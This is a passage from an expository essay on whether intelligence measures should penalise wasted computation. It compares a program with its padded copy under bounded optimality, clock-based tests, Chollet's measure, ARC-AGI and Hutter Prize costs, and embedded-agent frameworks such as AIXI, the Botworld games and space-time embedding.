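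### Four ways to charge

Penalizing computation requires choosing a rule. Suppose the earlier program, with a universal intelligence score of 0.55, uses 1 unit of computation, and its padded variant uses 2. A trivial program that always outputs the same action scores 0.1 and uses 0.01 units. The table compares four rules: dividing the score by the computation used, subtracting 0.1 per unit, giving 0 to any program that uses more than 1.5 units, and using computation only to break ties.

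| Program | Score | Cost | Score divided by cost | Score minus 0.1 per unit | Budget of 1.5 | Rank if cost only breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Padded variant | 0.55 | 2 | 0.275 | 0.35 | 0 | 2 |
| Trivial program | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.099 | 0.1 | 3 |

All four rules rank the original above its padded variant, but they rank the trivial program differently. Dividing by the computation charge puts it first, with about 18 times the original's value. Because the universal intelligence score can't exceed 1, no program with a charge above 0.1 could match the trivial program's value. Cutting its charge to a tenth would multiply its value by ten without improving any of its actions. Dividing the reward separately in each environment doesn't fix this, because the trivial program's charge is low in all of them.

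Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, weighted by how probable those goals and environments are. This definition is meant to suit humans and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" normalises this ability by the computational resources the agent uses. If normalising means dividing, the padded variant gets half the original's score, as it arguably should, but the measure also favours programs that use very little computation even if they achieve very little.

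In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, measures an achievement by its rarity, so a result is worth 40 bits if only one in $2^{40}$ possible results is as good. An earlier suggestion was to divide these bits by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this makes little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that the method was "very naive". Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. At one operation per guess, random guessing takes about a trillion operations to reach 40 bits, so the first mind does no better than chance. Reaching 80 bits by guessing takes about $10^{24}$ operations, some 600 billion times as many as the second mind needs.

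Hanson suggested using a production function, which describes how output depends on inputs. For a program, this could be a curve showing its score at each budget. The original's curve rises to 0.55 at a budget of 1, and the padded variant's rises to 0.55 at a budget of 2. The original scores at least as well as the padded variant at every budget and better at some.

This comparison doesn't require deciding how heavily to penalize computation, but it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, the trivial program does better than the original on budgets from 0.01 up to 1, and worse on larger ones. Yudkowsky accepts that a partial ordering of this kind, based on performance with the same resources, may be all we can get. Given 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments, he argues, human engineers would produce far better designs than natural selection, but a measure that ignored resources would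 make the two look equally intelligent.

Subtracting a penalty for computation from each program's score gives a complete ranking, but the order depends on the size of the penalty. With any positive penalty, the original ranks above the padded variant. Above about 0.23 per unit, the trivial program ranks above the padded variant, and above about 0.45 it ranks above the original too.

Like the step limits described earlier, a hard computation budget distinguishes the two programs only if the original stays within it and the padded variant doesn't. Here, the budget must be at least 1 but less than 2.

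Using the amount of computation only to break ties always separates the original program from its padded variant, and it never ranks a program above one with a higher score. But even the smallest difference in score then outweighs any difference in computation. A program that scored 0.5501 and needed a billion years for each action would rank above the original.

### Bounded optimality

A charge doesn't have to be a separate term in the score. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, let computation affect performance directly. Their agent consists of a program $l$ and a machine $M$ that runs it. In each time step the machine executes a limited number of instructions and outputs an action, which may be a null action if the program is still thinking. The environment moves on in the meantime. A program is bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine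 has a higher expected performance:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs the machine can run, $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with their probabilities, and $V$ is the expected value of what happens when the machine runs the program in those environments.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with tournament chess. A program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and would lose on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Because this number is finite, at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules. Such a program is bounded-optimal for this machine, whether or not its policy has a fastest program in the sense of Blum's theory.

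In this framework, a padded program can behave differently from the original. Behaviour includes the output at every time step, even null actions, so a program that does nothing for another thousand steps implements a different function from one that acts at once. How much the delay lowers its score depends on the kind of time pressure.

Russell and Subramanian analyse simple agents that choose among decision rules, where rule $i$ takes time $t_i$ and leads to an action with expected reward $q_i$. Each decision is a separate episode. Their example is a machine that sorts mail and must route each letter before the next one arrives. They prove two results that correspond to rules in the table:

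- With a known deadline, the best program runs the single rule with the highest $q_i$ among those that finish in time. This is a hard budget, so padding costs nothing as long as the rule still finishes.
- With a fixed cost $c$ per unit of time, the best program runs the rule with the highest $q_i - c\,t_i$. This is subtraction, so every unit of padding costs something.

An uncertain deadline also removes the slack that lets a program waste time without lowering its score. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the program must then use the best answer it has found. It first runs a rule that takes 2 seconds and is worth 0.2, then one that takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5. The deadline falls between the two answers with probability 0.5 and after both with probability 0.3, so the program's value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the program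 wastes one second at the start, it finds its answers after 3 and 8 seconds, and its value falls to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20.

### Forgiving a constant factor

Exact bounded optimality is hard to prove for complicated agents, and it depends on small details of the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define asymptotic bounded optimality, which is more lenient. A program $l$ has this property if there is a fixed factor $k$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and all sufficiently complex environments,

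$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \geq V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}).$$

$kM$ is the same machine sped up $k$ times, and $V^*$ is the program's worst result across environments of complexity $n$. A program passes if it can match every rival when run on a faster machine. Speeding up the machine differs from giving the program more time, because these programs control how long they compute and trade time against the quality of their answers.

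A program padded by a fixed factor can still meet this definition. If the original passes with a speed-up of $k$, a copy that takes ten times as many steps passes with a speed-up of $10k$, since it then acts at exactly the same moments. A program whose padding grows without bound can fail, because the padding eventually exceeds any fixed speed-up. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that passes in a nontrivial setting, unless $k$ were enormous.

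If a standard for judging programs allows the use of a machine four times as fast, a single program can meet it under many kinds of time pressure. This universal program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 unit, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on. On the faster machine, its answer at any moment is at least as good as that of a program designed for one particular pattern of deadlines. It stops when it receives a signal that the deadline has come or when its answer reaches a target quality, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance how much delay reduces an answer's value. But the standard can't distinguish a program from a copy that takes twice as long.

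### A test that uses a clock

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that could be given to any agent, from a slow animal to a fast computer. They objected to ignoring time because an inefficient exhaustive search might then count as intelligent, and building intelligent systems would seem easier than it is. But a fixed time limit per action would be hard to set for such different agents. Their test adjusts itself instead:

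1. Begin with a very simple environment and a time slot of one microsecond.
2. Let the agent act until the slot ends, and record its average reward, which lies between −1 and 1. A random agent can expect 0.
3. Choose a more complex environment after a positive reward and a simpler one after a negative reward. Lengthen the time slot by half.
4. Continue for as long as time allows. The score is the average over all rounds.

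Hernández-Orallo and Dowe average the rewards because a very fast agent that was barely better than random could otherwise collect a large total. But with averaging, an agent could act at random until it got lucky and then stop. To prevent this, they discard the latest rewards in proportion to the time since the last action. If an agent acts ten times in the first half of a slot and then stops, only its first five rewards count.

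An agent scores nothing until the slots are long enough for it to act. A program that needs one second per action gets 0 in the first 35 rounds, which take about three seconds in total. A padded copy that needs two seconds per action gets 0 in one more round. A copy that needs a thousand seconds gets 0 in only 17 more rounds than the original, but it waits at least 64 minutes for its first reward.

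Suppose the original and the copy that runs a thousand times slower both average 0.5 in every round in which they have time to act. After 60 rounds, or about 20 hours, the original scores 0.21 and the copy 0.07. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that speed matters less the longer the test lasts, but its effect fades very slowly. Halving the gap between the scores would take another 60 rounds, and because each slot is 50% longer than the last, the test would last about 86 million years. A large slowdown therefore lowers the score in any practical test.

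They also give a version that measures the slots in interaction cycles instead of seconds, and there the original and its padded copy get the same score.

### Experience before computation

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. This efficiency concerns information in the first place, not computation. Each task contributes roughly

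$$\text{expected value of} \quad \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

to the score, with a further weight for the importance of the task. Priors measure how much of the task's solution the system contains before training, and experience measures how much relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is high if the solution differs greatly from anything that the initial system and the training examples already provide. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with difficulty 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs 0.2 of experience and gets 0.6/0.3 = 2, while the other needs 0.7 and gets 0.75.

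A padded learner sees the same examples and acquires the same skills, so a million useless steps per decision don't affect Chollet's score. The code for the counting loop could change the score very slightly, because Chollet calculates priors from the system's initial program. Unused code can have a much larger effect. If someone adds the complete solution to a task in a part of the program that never runs, the system's behaviour and speed stay the same, but its priors rise to almost 1, the task's generalisation difficulty falls to almost 0, and its score on that task falls sharply. Chollet's formula can therefore give different scores to two programs with the same policy, but because of the information they store rather than the computation they waste.

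Chollet describes penalties for computation as optional additions to a score. A score could penalise the computation a system uses to learn a skill, or the computation the finished skill uses each time it runs. Padding could slow either stage without slowing the other, so a slow learner might still produce a fast chess program. Chollet also lists delay, energy and risk as things a score could penalise, but considers information efficiency the most useful measure for advancing AI research at present.

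### Hardware, prices and AIXI

A program's running time depends on the machine that runs it. If the machine in the four-rule example becomes twice as fast, the running times of the original and its padded variant fall from 1 and 2 to 0.5 and 1. Both are now within the time limit of 1.5, so they tie. Some compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, delete a loop if nothing uses its result, so the two programs would run equally fast. A computer with two processors could do the useless counting on one while the other works out the action. The padded variant would then take no longer than the original, but it would still use more energy.

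The weights a score gives to time and memory matter most when one program saves time and another saves memory. Merge sort is usually faster than insertion sort on long lists, but its standard version needs extra memory, so either could score better depending on the weights. Market prices offer a common unit, but Yudkowsky objects that they only leave the valuation to whoever trades in the market. An observer also can't infer the right weights from an agent's choices. If an agent gives up two units of processor time for one unit of memory, memory may be worth more, or the agent may use its processor badly.

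If the machine actually runs the useless steps, the padded variant scores lower than the original under any positive penalty for computation, because it behaves identically but computes more. The size of the penalty still matters for deciding how much lower it scores, or for comparing it with a program that has a different policy.

Charging for computation can also reverse Hutter's ranking of AIXItl. With the limits used earlier, AIXItl takes about $10^{12}$ steps per cycle, while each of its candidates takes at most $10^6$. A budget of $10^9$ steps admits every candidate but excludes AIXItl, even though AIXItl's claims about future reward are at least as high as those of any candidate with a short enough proof.

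No ordinary program computes AIXI's policy, so AIXI has no finite amount of computation to use in these rules. If that amount is treated as infinite, dividing by it gives AIXI a score of 0, subtracting it gives minus infinity, and AIXI exceeds every budget. The trivial program beats it under all three rules. Padded AIXI gets the same results, so charging for computation doesn't distinguish the two. Using computation only to break ties leaves AIXI at the top but can't rank it above its padded copy, because both amounts are infinite.

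AIXI's steps can be counted on a machine with an oracle, but someone has to decide how many steps a call to the oracle counts as. If the oracle returns AIXI's next action and each call counts as one step, AIXI takes very few steps, and padding could account for almost all the steps its padded copy takes. If each call counts as a trillion steps, a million useless steps make almost no difference. No known computer includes such an oracle, so physical computers provide no guidance on how many steps to assign to a call.

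### Costs in current evaluations

Organisations that test AI systems often report the cost separately and leave readers to weigh it against the score. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tests systems on sets of unfamiliar puzzles called ARC-AGI. Its current policy limits each test run to $10,000 and requires outside submissions to finish within 12 hours. It does not limit the computation used to train a model. The foundation calculates costs from retail prices, which are usually set per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Useless reasoning therefore raises a model's reported cost, but a delay that adds no tokens does not. A price cut lowers the reported cost even if the model stays the same.

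Participants in the foundation's competitions have a tighter budget. In June 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* listed it as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the tasks at 20 cents per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The software around a model can greatly affect its score and cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, using the standard software. The run cost $26,000, well above the policy's $10,000 limit. Simon Willison notes that the model scored 99.9% for $19,000 with OpenAI's own software, which let it reuse its earlier reasoning. The second result is better and cheaper, so ranking the two doesn't require a price for computation.

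The ARC-AGI-3 score ignores computation. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes intelligence as efficiency but measures it only by the number of actions an agent takes to solve a new game. Reasoning steps don't count as actions, and the game pauses while the agent thinks. According to The Decoder, the score for each part of a game divides the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players by the number the agent took, and squares the result. An agent that needs twice as many actions as this person gets a quarter of the credit for that part. Thinking longer doesn't lower the score, so a padded variant ties with the original, although its reported cost may be higher.

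The Hutter Prize, a competition to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia text, scores each entry by the size of the compressed text plus the size of the program that restores it. Padding a program with a short counting loop adds only a few bytes, so it hardly affects the score if the program stays within the hardware limits. The writer Gwern argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026) that counting program size rules out modern AI models. A model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to offset its extra size.

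Gwern proposes replacing this charge with a fixed computing budget for making predictions. Entrants would submit programs that predict future edits to Wikipedia, so that nobody could store the answers in advance. They would also receive the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them. A copy of the champion, padded or not, would score zero even if it met the budget, because its predictions would be the same.

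## When the environment can detect the extra computation

A physical environment can penalise extra computation directly, without an evaluator adding a penalty, because useless steps take time, use energy and produce heat. A program and its padded variant therefore behave identically only if "behaviour" means just the sequence of actions. No other aspect of behaviour affects the universal intelligence score, because the environment waits for each action. If the environment does not wait, the padded variant can earn a different reward from the original program.

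### A world that changes every 10 milliseconds

Suppose a lamp points left or right and resets to a random direction every 10 milliseconds. An agent earns 1 if it presses the button for the lamp's current direction before the next reset. One program reads each direction and presses the matching button 6 milliseconds later, so it earns 100 per second. Its padded variant counts for another 10 milliseconds before it presses. It reads the first direction at 0 milliseconds and responds at 16, but the lamp resets at 10, so the answer is right only half the time. The variant then waits for the next direction, at 20 milliseconds. It therefore answers 50 times per second and earns about 25 per second.

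Whether these programs have the same policy depends on whether the clock keeps running while they compute. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes bounded optimality with time steps of, for example, 0.01 seconds and a default action for any step in which the program has no answer ready. If the default is to press nothing and the lamp points left and then right, the original outputs "left, right" and the padded variant outputs "nothing, left", so their policies differ. If the clock stopped until each answer arrived, both programs would make the same presses for the same readings, so their policies would be the same. Three milliseconds of padding would make no difference on either clock, because an answer after 9 milliseconds still arrives before the lamp changes.

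A delay can also help. Suppose the lamp strictly alternates, and the environment rewards pressing the button for the previous direction. The padded variant is then always right because its answers arrive late, while the original is always wrong.

| World | Original, reward per second | Padded variant, reward per second |
|---|---|---|
| Random lamp, match the current direction | 100 | about 25 |
| Alternating lamp, match the current direction | 100 | 0 |
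| Alternating lamp, match the previous direction | 0 | 50 |

A program that learned from its rewards could escape both zeros by pressing the opposite button. But the padded variant couldn't learn to do better with the random lamp, because it has to commit to an answer before the lamp's next direction is determined. Speed is a lasting advantage here because a fast program can learn to wait, while a slow one can't learn to answer sooner. The padded variant still wins in one of the three worlds, so ranking the programs over all worlds again requires weighting them.

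### Energy, memory and errors

A robot with a 1,000-joule battery can make 1,000 decisions at one joule each. If padding doubles the energy per decision, the robot stops after 500, even though those decisions match the unpadded program's first 500. On mains power, the padding would raise the electricity bill without changing the robot's reward.

Counting to $10^{12}$ takes 40 bits of memory. Another process on the same machine might need those bits, or an observer might read them during the count. Once the program has erased the count, an observer can no longer find it in memory. Orseau and Ring point out that a real environment may be able to read and even overwrite the memory that holds an agent's past and its source code. They warn that an agent that doesn't recognise this may tend toward highly risky behaviour.

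A longer computation also gives faults more time to occur. If stray radiation has a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling a computation each second, a program that takes one second per decision makes about one faulty decision in a million. A copy padded to take 1,000 seconds per decision makes about one in a thousand. The two programs compute the same policy on an ideal machine, but on this one they take the same actions with different frequencies.

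### Opponents that read source code

An opponent that can read a program's code may react to the padding before the program runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose a program reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if the code matches its own text exactly. Two copies of this program cooperate. If the second copy is padded with one useless instruction, it still computes the same function, so it cooperates with any program that has the original text, including the first copy. But the first copy finds a mismatch and defects, which gives the padded copy the worst result in the game. A different program could search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and might cooperate with the padded copy if the proof is short.

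Cooperation between similar agents doesn't have to depend on their code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and treat their own choices as evidence about agents like themselves. Such an agent cooperates with a twin because it expects the twin to cooperate when it does. Padding the twin shouldn't change this reasoning, because the agent's hypotheses are probability distributions over histories of actions and observations, and each gets its weight from all the programs that generate it, fast or slow. These agents are "embedded" in that they are part of the world they predict, but their thinking takes no time in it. The paper also leaves out agents that modify their own policies or whose policies the environment modifies.

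### A trade that requires self-modification

The Precommitment game, published online in 2014, shows how inspecting code can defeat AIXItl. It takes place in Botworld, a grid world in which each robot's program runs on a simulated computer inside the world. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1, and another called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. Rob's reward is the value of the cargo in the left cell after five steps, if Rob is there too.

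Omega will trade, but only with a robot that has visibly committed itself. It can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it checks whether the first eight registers of Rob's memory have a prescribed form. This test rejects some honest robots, which Omega accepts as the price of never trusting a dishonest one. A successful trade has five steps:

1. Rob moves to the right cell, where Omega can inspect it.
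2. Rob rewrites its registers so that they will make it drop its cargo in the next step and then wait.
3. Both robots drop their cargo.
4. Rob picks up the \$100.
5. Rob returns to the left cell.

A short program written for the game collects the \$100, but AIXItl never does, even with enormous limits and endless repetitions of the game. It controls only the output register, which determines Rob's next movement, and can't rewrite the registers that contain its own program. AIXItl fails only when it runs on Rob's own computer; outside Botworld, it could design a winning program for Rob.

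The effect of padding a winning program depends on where the padding goes. Omega checks only eight registers, and a single extra instruction there breaks the prescribed form and leaves Rob with at most \$1. Useless instructions in the other registers do no harm if they don't delay Rob's actions. But the prescribed form itself includes two loops that do nothing except wait for the next step. A program that made the same movements without these loops would fail the inspection, so Omega rewards one particular kind of idle computation.

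Several commenters disputed the diagnosis. One blamed the connection between AIXItl and the robot's body. Any physical AIXItl needs a component that turns its output into actions, and if that component can't move the robot right, no program can make it go right, however intelligent. The commenter argued that giving the component access to the registers would leave AIXItl unchanged, but expected the robot to kill itself by experimenting before it could solve the problem. The game's designer replied that a machine whose actions overwrite its program may stop being AIXItl after its first action, in which case the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply to it. Another commenter also expected such a machine to replace itself with something useless before it learned how the world works.

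A third proposed a safeguard in which AIXItl would output a temporary program, and the machine would back up AIXItl, run the temporary program to the end and then restore AIXItl. This could win the trade, since Omega doesn't inspect the registers that would hold the backup. But AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die, and a stricter Omega might object to the backup. The proposal weakens the claim that a machine running AIXItl can't rewrite its code, although the component that saves and restores the backup does part of the rewriting.

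### An opponent that measures waste heat

The same designer's HeatingUp game needs no access to code. Rob chooses to cooperate or exploit, and Omega chooses to cooperate or defect. Rob can exploit only after doing a lot of computation.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | Rob 2, Omega 2 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |

Omega can measure Rob's temperature but can't see what Rob is computing, and it defects if and only if Rob heats up. A short program that always cooperates stays cool and earns 2. A padded variant that counts for long enough to warm the machine also cooperates, but earns 1. The padding doesn't change the action or, in this game, its timing, so the whole difference in earnings comes from the heat.

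AIXItl also earns 1, because it runs a vast number of candidate programs in every cycle and can't suspend them for one game. Further padding doesn't lower its reward, since Omega already defects. The game's designer presents it as a simplified version of situations that physical agents could meet, and concludes that AIXItl is not the ideal for physical agents, however useful it is as a model.

One commenter suggested that Rob could benefit from staying hot. If Rob runs intensive computations in every round but usually cooperates, Omega can't tell from Rob's temperature when Rob will exploit it. Suppose Rob exploits in 40% of rounds. An Omega that always cooperates earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per round on average, more than the 1 it gets by defecting. Rob earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, more than the 2 it would earn by staying cool. Padding helps Rob here because the useless computation hides the useful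 computation. The designer answered that this works only if Omega can change its strategy. If Omega has committed to defecting whenever Rob is hot, Rob earns 1 in every round.

Another commenter objected that people would fail too, because nobody can will their brain to stop producing heat. A third proposed a bath of ice water and some alcohol. The designer considered human ability irrelevant, since an ideal agent should win the game whether or not people can.

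### Whether AIXI could learn that it is a machine

AIXI's inability to protect or alter its own program might come from a lack of knowledge that experience could supply. Solomonoff's prior includes every computable model of the world, including detailed simulations of a robot whose circuits approximate AIXI. A commenter on the two games argued that such a model could become the leading hypothesis after enough observations, and that AIXI would then in effect have learned about its own body.

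The same commenter later found where this fails. A simulated world can show how the robot's movements change what its camera sees. But the simulation never determines the robot's next action, because AIXI's formula sets that by taking a maximum over the agent's actions. The formula has no term for events that change how the agent chooses. AIXI could therefore learn that a cosmic ray will alter the robot's memory, but it would still expect to choose its later actions in the usual way. According to another participant, AIXItl wouldn't pay a penny to stop the ray.

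AIXI can partly account for self-modification because its hypotheses include worlds where, after some moment, a successor program's output takes effect instead of its own. From outside, self-modification looks roughly like this. Critics replied that the successor must be computable, so it can't be AIXI itself. AIXI would also have to consider such a world likely before it had ever seen a modification, and one careless experiment could destroy the robot first.

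The same limitation applies to padding. AIXI could learn from a thermometer that the robot gets hot in every cycle, but it couldn't plan to cool the robot by thinking less, because thinking less isn't one of its actions. Orseau and Ring point out more generally that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine, as currently defined, can neither predict nor control how their actions affect the device that computes them.

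### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the most direct repair. They compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. Their alternative, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's prior to the entire sequence of actions and percepts (observations paired with rewards), so the agent's actions need an explanation just as its observations do. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails.

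If $h$ is the history so far and $\xi_U$ is the universal prior over whole sequences, joint AIXI predicts the percept $e$ that follows action $a$ with

$$\xi_U(e \mid h\,a) = \frac{\xi_U(h\,a\,e)}{\xi_U(h\,a)}.$$

The action appears in the denominator, so choosing it changes the weights of the hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. In the first, the agent goes left with probability 90% and earns a reward of 1 whatever it does. In the second, it goes left with probability 10% and always earns nothing. Going left raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 90%, so joint AIXI expects 0.9 from going left and 0.1 from going right. Ordinary AIXI doesn't treat its action as evidence, so it expects 0.5 from either. Joint AIXI prefers to go left because doing so is evidence for the hypothesis in which it earns the reward, even though going left doesn't affect the reward in either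 hypothesis. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory.

Treating actions as evidence can make the agent's predictions worse. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which the reward equals the action, which is either 0 or 1. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's prior gives the whole series of correct rewards a probability that falls to zero. Under AIXI's prior, the probability of the same series never falls below a fixed positive value, because that prior gives some weight to the environment that produces it.

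Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy. Solomonoff's prior reserves some probability for sequences that end. If it is rescaled so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols always add up to 1, it eventually predicts every deterministic computable environment correctly, whatever the actions. Whether this works for random environments is an open question, and they think it unlikely.

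Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave. The failure requires an adversary to pick an uncomputable sequence of actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Meulemans and colleagues raise a different problem. Joint AIXI is probably too hard to compute to appear in its own hypotheses, so it may be unable to represent even its interaction with a computable environment.

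Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about reflective AIXI. It uses an oracle that answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, so the agent can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. An anytime algorithm can approximate reflective AIXI, but reflective AIXI itself still assumes unlimited computation. It is also unclear how the agent would treat its own improvement.

Joint AIXI and padded joint AIXI tie for the same reason as ordinary AIXI and its padded copy. The sequences record only actions and percepts, so heat or delay would matter only if it showed up in an observation or a reward. For the extra computation to matter, the world therefore has to run the agent's program, and it isn't enough for the agent to predict its own actions.

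### Scoring a program as part of the world

Orseau and Ring reach this point in three stages, the first of which combines Legg and Hutter's score with bounded optimality. On each turn, an agent produces an action and the program it will run next, within a fixed number of computation steps and bits of memory. The environment receives only the action. Padding matters at this stage if it makes the agent exceed either limit.

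In the second stage, called space embedding, the agent's code and memory lie inside the environment, which can read and change them. A separate device with unlimited computing power still runs the code and returns the result immediately. A counting loop in the code therefore takes no time, but the environment can detect it.

Space-time embedding removes the separate device. The environment itself runs the agent's program and determines how much computation it gets, so the score needs no time limit. Write $\pi_1$ for the agent's initial program and $\pi_t$ for the contents of the agent's part of the world at time $t$. The value after the first $t-1$ moments is

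$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[ \gamma_t \, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \right].$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probabilities of what the world does next, $u$ measures how good the resulting history is, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to time $t$. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those up to a fixed length, which represents the number of bits its programmers are prepared to write. Afterwards, the agent can grow or shrink as the world's laws allow.

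Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent is a square of cells, and it earns 1 for each moment that a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. Suppose a glider arrives after 10 moments. The original program works out how to dodge it in 6 moments and survives, but a padded variant that needs 16 is destroyed before it finishes, so the original scores higher. If no glider ever comes, the two tie. The padded variant's extra cells might also absorb a glider, and then it would outlive the original.

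In the turn-taking model, no choice of weights could separate a program from its padded variant, but embedding removes that guarantee. Orseau and Ring note that once the environment contains an agent's code, each agent has some environment that always gives it 0 and gives every other agent 1. One such environment punishes only the original program, and another punishes only its padded variant. The ranking therefore depends on $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in. A realistic $\rho$ would usually favour the faster program, because deadlines and limited energy are common and rewards for useless loops are rare. But Orseau and Ring say that we have very little insight into $\rho$. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

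### Scoring the decision to build an agent

Another proposal makes the score the value of a decision. It asks how good the physical world can be expected to be if whoever builds the agent gives it program $q$. The idea comes from updateless decision theory, which evaluates a choice by everything that would follow if one's decision procedure made it, including what copies of that procedure would do. The score is

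$$I_U(q) := \mathbf{E}_T\Big[\mathbf{E}_D\big[\mathbf{E}_L[\,U(Y(D)) \mid Q(X(T)) = q\,]\big] \,\Big|\, N\Big].$$

The formula involves two worlds. $X$ is an ideal world in which the agent's hardware always follows its specification $N$, and $Q$ extracts the agent's program from it. $Y$ is the physical world, where an anvil can crush the hardware, and $U$ measures how good that world is. $T$ and $D$ are random programs that generate the two worlds, with simpler programs more likely. The remaining average, $\mathbf{E}_L$, covers uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as what would happen in $Y$ if the program in $X$ were $q$.

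The score depends on the program's code as well as its policy, so a padded variant can score differently from the original. If the padding makes the machine in $Y$ run hot or produce its output late, $U$ can reflect the consequences. If the padding has no effect in $Y$, the scores ought to be equal, but the definition of $\mathbf{E}_L$ doesn't guarantee it. $\mathbf{E}_L$ estimates each mathematical fact from random proofs, giving shorter proofs more weight, and a proof about the padded program may need extra lines to show that the loop is harmless. The estimate stays the same if those lines lengthen the proofs on both sides of a question equally. Otherwise, the two scores could differ even though the programs have the same effects.

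Such a gap would reflect a difference in how easy the programs are to reason about, which seems a poor basis for calling one more intelligent. The proposal's author acknowledged that the proposal needs a more sophisticated way to handle mathematical uncertainty, at least for agents that reason about their own proofs.

### The machine that interprets the program

Each of these results depends on the machine as well as the program. Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, concludes that software has no performance of its own. If $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is whatever interprets it and $f_3$ is the world in which it succeeds or fails, then success depends on $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, and a claim about $f_1$ alone is subjective because it leaves out the interpreter. Bennett calls the contrary view computational dualism, after Descartes, who held that mind and body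 interact through the pineal gland. The modern version replaces the mind with software and the gland with the interpreter.

If $f_2$ includes a compiler that deletes the padded program's counting loop, the original and padded programs become the same physical process. If $f_2$ runs the loop but $f_3$ waits for the answer, they still earn the same reward. If $f_2$ runs the loop and the lamp changes every 10 milliseconds, they earn different rewards. Each program's text is the same in all three cases, so the argument supports ranking the two programs on a particular machine in a particular world. It doesn't show that the unpadded program is better in itself, which is the kind of claim Bennett rejects.

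Bennett's main evidence is weaker for this purpose. It is Leike and Hutter's finding that Legg and Hutter's measure is entirely subjective because it depends on the reference machine. But the reference machine only sets the weights of environments and never runs the agent, and a program and its padded variant score the same whatever the weights. The comparison with a computer running software is only an analogy, and Bennett admits to "significant abuse of notation" in drawing it.

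Bennett's alternative also does not favour the unpadded program over a padded variant that behaves identically. It treats mind, body and environment as a single system, but describes that system "in a purely behaviourist manner", by its inputs and outputs. It recommends choosing the "weakest" correct policy, the one that rules out the fewest possibilities while still doing the task. Weakness depends on what a policy does, not on how it is written. If the description includes only actions, the original and its padded variant have the same weakness. If it also includes the memory cells that hold the count, the two differ, but so do their outputs, and they no longer behave identically.

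A later survey, *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), defines intelligence as adaptability, which includes energy efficiency. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. A machine running the original program can complete tasks with tighter deadlines or smaller batteries than the same machine running the padded variant. But the padded variant can complete a few tasks that the original can't, such as matching the alternating lamp's previous direction. With those tasks included, neither system can complete every task the other can, so this definition doesn't rank either above the other.

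## Whether intelligence lies in the behaviour or in the process

If an environment responds only to a program's actions, any difference in intelligence between the program and its padded variant would have to lie in the process that produces those actions. Ned Block argued that a difference in process alone can matter, using the example of an imaginary machine that stores all its replies in advance. Some philosophers deny that it can.

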